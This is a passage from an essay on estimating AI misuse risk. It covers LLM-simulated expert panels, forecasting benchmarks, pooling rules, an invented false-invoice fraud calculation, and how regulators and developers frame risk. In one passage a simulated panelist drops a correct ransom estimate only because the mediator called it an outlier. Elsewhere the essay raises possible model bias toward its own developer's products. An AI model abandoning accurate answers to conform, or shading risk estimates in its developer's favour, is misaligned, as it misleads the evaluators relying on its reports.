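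SaferAI had already simulated experts for its own risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas and only one round, because a second round hadn't noticeably improved the estimates. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average and by at most 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage per success were all 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In places, the simulated and human estimates of the increase in risk differed by more than a factor of ten, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulated estimates may be systematically too low.

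Sonnet 4.5 gave lower counts than the human experts and Opus 4.1 gave higher ones, although Anthropic developed both models. The prompts also differed, but an evaluator still can't measure one simulated panel's bias and use it to correct another's.

The simulated experts in SaferAI's study also sometimes estimated a lower risk from AI that could solve a harder exercise, even though they were told it could solve all the easier ones. The estimates may have reflected how relevant each exercise was to the attack, or the ranking of the exercises may have been wrong. The human experts' estimates rose more steadily with difficulty, perhaps because the experts saw all the exercises together.

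Outside cybercrime, Lorenz and Fritz used simulated panels to repeat a 2019 study in which 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under high warming, the simulated panels' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the experts' median of 120 mm. Adding newer observations to the GPT-5.1 panel's briefing lowered its medians by 11% to 28%. The observations covered only a few years and almost exactly matched the earlier trend, so it isn't obvious that they justified cutting an estimate for 2300 by a fifth.

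A simulated panel that reproduced human experts' answers exactly would also reproduce their mistakes. The virologists surveyed by Parry and colleagues, for example, greatly overestimated how well the novices in Active Site's trial would do.

### The ransom question

One disagreement in the ransomware study was about the wording. The experts' worksheet listed two baseline figures, a 30% payment rate among victims and an average payment of $550,000 among those who pay. The question was about the average ransom across successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000. On each model, four of the five simulated panelists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000.

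The simulated panelists' reading fits the wording, but the risk model has a separate step for whether the victim pays. Using $165,000 would have counted refusals twice and made the expected ransom less than a third of the correct amount.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the panelists' written reasons and the longer reasoning the models produced before answering. With Opus 4.1, the multiplication appeared only in the longer reasoning, so anyone who read only the written reasons would have missed it. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist's estimate for the weakest AI was within 6% of $550,000.

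This is probably the best argument for simulated panels so far. An organiser could use one to find ambiguous questions before human experts spend weeks answering them. But this misreading was easy to notice because the answers were far below the baseline, and a misreading that shifted an estimate by 20% might go undetected.

### False agreement among panelists

Averaging works best when the estimates have different errors, and five copies of one model may all make the same mistake. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the personas differed by 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. The assigned expertise also made little difference in the pilot, where replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed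 the estimates by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

A standard formula shows how little a larger panel helps when its members' errors are correlated. If n panelists are equally accurate and the correlation between any two panelists' errors is ρ, then:

equivalent number of independent panelists = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If panelists' errors have a correlation of 0.8, five panelists are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.25. Human experts also share errors because they read the same reports, but their different careers probably make their errors less correlated.

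Discussion can make the problem worse. In the first round of the ransom question, one Opus 4.1 panelist used the intended baseline and answered $575,000. The mediator then reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest. The panelist cut its answer to $275,000, and its stated reason was that it had been "an outlier on the high side". This change made the panel's estimates agree more closely but moved the panel further from the right answer.

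Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between models, because the final spread is too narrow. An evaluator could also run every question on models from several developers and reserve the human experts for the factors on which the models disagree most. On current evidence, those would mainly be counts. Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues also suggested having human experts write down what they know about a subject and adding it to the models' instructions.

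### Forecasting records

AI has a much stronger record on ordinary forecasting questions, whose outcomes eventually become known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute has to extrapolate to newer questions.

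*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four professionals still did better individually than every bot.

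A team of all 274 bots did much worse, finishing 12.08 points behind the professionals, so the choice of bots mattered a great deal. Organisers can identify the best bots only from questions with known answers, and an evaluator choosing a model to estimate the number of ransomware groups has no such questions to use.

Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on questions taken from prediction markets. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had demonstrably beaten that price. A system can do well on these questions by staying close to the market price, but it has no such price to start from when estimating a criminal's chance of writing working malware.

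The quantities in a risk model are also harder to check than an election forecast, which can be scored after the election. An example is the chance that a group with a certain level of skill, using AI of a certain capability, breaks into a certain type of company. This is a rate under stated assumptions. One successful attack is compatible with a rate of 5% or 50%, and many of the assumptions describe situations that will never occur. Good election forecasts are some evidence of general judgement, but they don't test whether a language model can estimate such a rate.

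Uplift is also hard to forecast because it compares two situations, at most one of which happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. Experts at the institute thought that AI had improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. The institute is now testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game much simpler than crime, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the outcomes.

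### Models estimating the effects of AI

Forecasts about AI itself are an exception to the good record. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. AI has since solved one of these famous open questions in mathematics. A simulated panel on AI misuse may also underestimate AI progress, since much of what a model has learned about AI concerns older systems. For example, GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so its estimates for newer AI depend heavily on what the evaluator puts in the briefing.

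A model may also be biased about its own developer's products. Its training could lead it to understate their risks, even if nobody intended this, or to overstate them by making it unusually cautious about misuse. The mixed results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 don't clearly support either possibility. Evaluators could test for this bias by asking the same question about an AI system twice, attributing the system once to the model's own developer and once to a competitor. The difference between the two risk estimates would measure the bias.

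## Combining the evidence into one probability

No single method measures every step that determines how likely a harm is to be carried out. Records of misuse give evidence about intent, trials give evidence about success, and panels have to estimate whatever nobody has measured. An evaluator who wants a single probability therefore has to multiply estimates of very different quality.

### An invented case

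Suppose a model sometimes gives detailed help with false-invoice fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier and asks a company to pay into a new bank account. The evaluator wants to estimate the probability that such a response leads to a theft of at least $10,000 within a year. For simplicity, each response goes to a different person.

The developer's reviewers read a random sample of 2,000 of these responses and the surrounding conversations, and judge that 40 of the users (2%) intend to commit fraud. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 1.4% to 2.7%. The reviewers also disagree about borderline cases, so the evaluator uses a wider range of 1% to 4%.

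In a trial, 120 volunteers try to get a false invoice past the accounts staff of companies that have agreed to take part, and no money moves. Eighteen of the 60 volunteers with the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 60 with only the internet.

Nobody has data on the other two factors, so a panel estimates them. It thinks 10% of people with intent would make a serious attempt. It also thinks only 10% of those who can pass the exercise would actually get the money, because staff may phone the real supplier and banks can stop payments.

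| Factor | Source | Best estimate | 90% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Misuse records | 2% | 1% to 4% | 9% |
| Attempt, given intent | Panel | 10% | 2.5% to 40% | 37% |
| Success at the exercise | Trial | 30% | 20% to 45% | 3% |
| Real theft, given success at the exercise | Panel | 10% | 2% to 50% | 50% |
| Execution likelihood | Product | 60 in a million | 6 to 580 in a million | 100% (rounded) |

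Each factor's range runs from the best estimate divided by some number to the best estimate multiplied by it. These numbers are 2, 4, 1.5 and 5. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the number for the product is:

ln(k) = √((ln 2)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 5)²) = 2.27, which gives k = 9.7

A factor's share of the uncertainty is its squared logarithm divided by the sum of the squared logarithms of all four factors. When the ranges are lopsided, a simulation like those in SaferAI's cybercrime models can estimate the shares instead.

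The trial is probably the most expensive evidence here, but it contributes almost none of the uncertainty, so even a perfect trial would reduce k only from 9.7 to 9.3. If banks and police could instead narrow the last factor's range from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2, the final range would shrink to about 10 to 340 in a million.

The right number for calculating expected harm is the average over the whole range, which is about 150 in a million. It is higher than the middle of the range, 60 in a million, because the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. An evaluator who has to give one probability for the next response should give the average.

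The uplift from the model is smaller than the total probability and less certain. Using the internet group's 20% success rate gives 40 in a million instead of 60, so the model adds 20 in a million. But the trial's 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points, which includes zero. The trial also can't show whether the model leads more people to try.

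### Pooling experts who disagree

The panel's 10% figures hide another choice, which is how to combine its members' answers. Suppose three experts give an event probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by three. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and then calculates:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃)^(1/3)

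pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

The last two columns show what happens when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Result | If 0.1% becomes 0.001% | If 20% becomes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | 7.0% | 20.4% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.4% |

The choice of pooling rule changes the estimate by a factor of five or more. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each of several rules gives the correct probability in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Averaging probabilities is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which, as when one expert on a panel understands the crime correctly and each is equally likely to be that expert. The geometric mean of odds is exact only in special cases, such as when two reports repeat the same evidence. The median makes sense if extreme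 answers are more likely to be mistakes than insights.

Tammet and colleagues also describe a rule for experts who start from the same prior probability and then see independent evidence. The evaluator multiplies their odds and corrects for having counted the prior more than once. For three experts with prior π, the formula is:

combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃ × ((1 − π) ÷ π)²

With a prior of 1%, the three experts' answers combine to 2.4%. With a prior of 0.1%, they combine to 72%, because the expert who said 20% must have seen very strong evidence to move so far from 0.1%. This rule is risky for estimating AI misuse, since experts who have all read the same few reports don't have independent evidence.

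The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to only 97.5%. The geometric mean also lets one unreliable expert with a tiny probability pull the result arbitrarily close to zero. A commenter responds with a lottery example in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, so one person's estimate is enough to make a ticket look well worth buying.

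The track record on ordinary questions favours averaging odds. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus compared the rules on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions. The geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight mattered more than the choice of rule. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also prefers averaging on the log-odds scale when combining several runs of an AI forecaster, for reasons it calls "empirical, not formal".

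This evidence is of little use for rare harms, because the forecasts in the Metaculus comparison ran only from 1% to 99%. For a severe harm, the arithmetic mean seems safer, because most of the expected damage comes from the possibility that the most worried expert is right. The geometric mean is reasonable for everyday questions with a record of scored forecasts. The evaluator should choose the rule before anyone sees the experts' answers, and should report the individual answers beside the result.

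### Steps, correlations and second tries

If an attack requires ten steps and each has an independent 80% chance of success, the whole attack has an 11% chance of success (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step, the chance is 35%. Two experts who gave these estimates would differ by only ten percentage points on each step but by a factor of about three on the whole attack.

| Assumption about the ten steps | 80% per step | 90% per step |
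|---|---|---|
| Independent, one try | 11% | 35% |
| Independent, one retry allowed at each step | 66% | 90% |
| Independent, ten tries at the whole attack | 68% | 99% |
| Perfectly correlated, so whoever passes one step passes all | 80% | 90% |

In practice, success at one step is usually correlated with success at the others, as with the experienced and beginner fraud groups in the earlier example. If half of attackers have a 95% chance at every step and half have a 65% chance, the average chance per step is still 80%, but the overall chance of completing all ten steps is 31%, compared with 11% if the steps were independent.

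The same correlation makes retries less useful. With ten tries at the whole attack, this mixed group has an average success rate of 56%, compared with 68% for identical attackers, because the weaker half mostly keep failing. The risk of arrest also limits retries. If each step has an independent 80% chance of success and each failed attack carries a 20% chance of an arrest that prevents further attempts, an attacker willing to keep trying indefinitely has only a 38% chance of ever succeeding.

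Murray and colleagues handle correlation by adding a common cause to the model, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several steps. They mention copulas, formulas that link uncertain quantities without naming a cause, but leave them out for simplicity. That is defensible, since someone would have to estimate the strength of each link, but their totals still assume independence wherever they haven't identified a common cause.

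Alternative routes need similar care. SaferAI's formula for independent routes gives a 44% chance that at least one works if their separate chances are 30% and 20%. Without knowing how the routes are related, the evaluator can say only that the chance is between 30% and 50%. Now suppose both routes require the same bank account to receive the money, which the attacker can get half the time. The formula that Tammet and colleagues give for a shared requirement, with s as its probability, is:

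P(at least one works) = p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ × p₂) ÷ s = 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 38%

Treating the routes as independent would count the chance of getting the account twice.

### Updating on a trial

An evaluator usually has an opinion about uplift before seeing a trial's results, and can use Bayes' rule to revise it. The evaluator multiplies the prior probability of each possible amount of uplift by how likely the trial's result would be if that amount were the true one, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%.

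If the prior and the trial result both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the answer is a weighted average of the two:

weight on the trial = 1 ÷ (1 + r²)

Here r is the width of the trial's interval divided by the width of the prior's, both on the logarithmic scale.

Suppose an evaluator believes that AI doubles a novice's chance of success in the laboratory, with a 95% range from no effect to a fourfold increase. The evaluator then sees the Active Site trial's ratio of 0.79. The table compares this trial with an invented one that has the same ratio, measured much more precisely.

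| | Estimated ratio | 95% range | Weight on the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 2.0 | 1.0 to 4.0 | |
| After the real trial (0.24 to 2.62) | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.9 | 25% |
| After the precise trial (0.60 to 1.04) | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.2 | 86% |

After the real trial, the evaluator should still think that AI probably helps, but after the precise one, they should think it probably makes little difference. At the same success rates, the precise trial would need about 19 times as many participants, or roughly 2,900 people.

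The calculation also assumes that the trial measured the quantity the evaluator cares about. The participants may differ from real attackers, and the models may be out of date. If these differences could plausibly shift the ratio by a factor of two in either direction, the evaluator should widen the trial's interval before updating. The weight on the precise trial then falls from 86% to 46%, while the weight on the real trial falls only from 25% to 20%. Once a trial is large enough, recruiting participants who resemble attackers improves the estimate more than recruiting additional participants.

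Evaluators also need to check what evidence the prior already includes. If a panel read about a trial before giving its estimate, updating on that trial would count it twice.

### What regulators and developers ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for a similar estimate. The code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each major risk. They must also model how the harm could occur and consider evidence such as past incidents.

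According to the chapter, the estimate can be a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate".

Companies decide whether a risk is acceptable mainly on the basis of a model's capabilities. They have to define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must also leave a safety margin for errors, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This gives developers a reason to track how accurate their own estimates are.

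In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls the code's requirements for risk modelling and estimation a major advance over current practice, but notes that companies still decide for themselves what risk is acceptable.

The companies' own policies mostly use capability thresholds. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. Past that threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This concerns uplift, but the policy doesn't define how large an increase is significant. Its threshold for automated research is more exact, and one test is whether AI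 progress has doubled in speed.

The test in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is similarly whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute lists that version alongside Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. Murray and colleagues cite frameworks from all three companies and observe that these frameworks set thresholds for capabilities rather than for the risk itself.

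Anthropic goes further in its Risk Reports, which the policy requires every three to six months and which must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. It gives its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. In a 2025 pilot report, it called the risk from one kind of misaligned behaviour "very low, but not completely negligible". In August 2026 it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both ratings concern what a model might do by itself, but the policy requires the same kind of assessment for weapons.

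Readers can't tell from the wording whether the estimate rose by 10% or tenfold. The August report also disclosed the eleven-month lapse in biological safeguards that The Next Web mentioned in its headline. Numerical estimates from before and after the lapse was discovered would have shown how much the company thought those safeguards mattered.

Verbal ratings can still be challenged. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research as very low. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. But a reviewer can more easily criticize the reasoning behind "very low" than say what the rating should have been.

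### The dispute over numbers

Murray and colleagues make the main case for using numbers. Yearly crime figures can contradict a number more clearly than a word such as "significantly". Regulators can also use numbers to set limits and compare AI with other industries. Most importantly, numbers expose disagreement. In the invoice case, two evaluators could both call the risk "low" when one means 6 in a million and the other means 580 in a million. Once they write down their factors, they may find that they disagree only about how often banks stop the payment.

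Nuclear safety offers some support for this view. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the figures, and the commission partly withdrew its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with minor failures. Engineers have far more data on reactor parts than evaluators have on criminals, though, so the comparison may make AI risk models look better than they are.

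The most common objection to combining the evidence into one probability is false precision. A figure of "60 in a million" looks like a measurement, even when seven-eighths of the uncertainty comes from a panel's guesses. SaferAI's researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but what happened to Senator Lugar's survey suggests that readers will ignore such warnings. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts to put numbers on safety arguments often relied on doubtful assumptions of independence.

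Anthropic defends a more flexible approach in its policy. It argues that AI is developing too quickly for the company to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments instead of fixed levels. Anthropic concedes that this creates a problem, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Critics of SaferAI's models worry more about the organiser's freedom to choose the formula, which can hide experts' disagreement about the total. The same freedom would let a developer reach the answer it wants. In the invoice case, an evaluator keen to release the model could put both of the panel's factors at 5% instead of 10% and get 15 in a million. A cautious one could put both at 20% and get 240 in a million. All these values are well inside the panel's ranges.

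Describing the risk in words instead of numbers doesn't prevent this, since a developer can choose "low" over "moderate" with even less explanation. A developer would do better to set the formula, the rule for pooling estimates and the acceptable level of risk before collecting the estimates, and to publish every factor with its range. If it set its limit at 100 in a million, it would then have to explain why it released a model whose best estimate is 60 in a million but whose average is 150.
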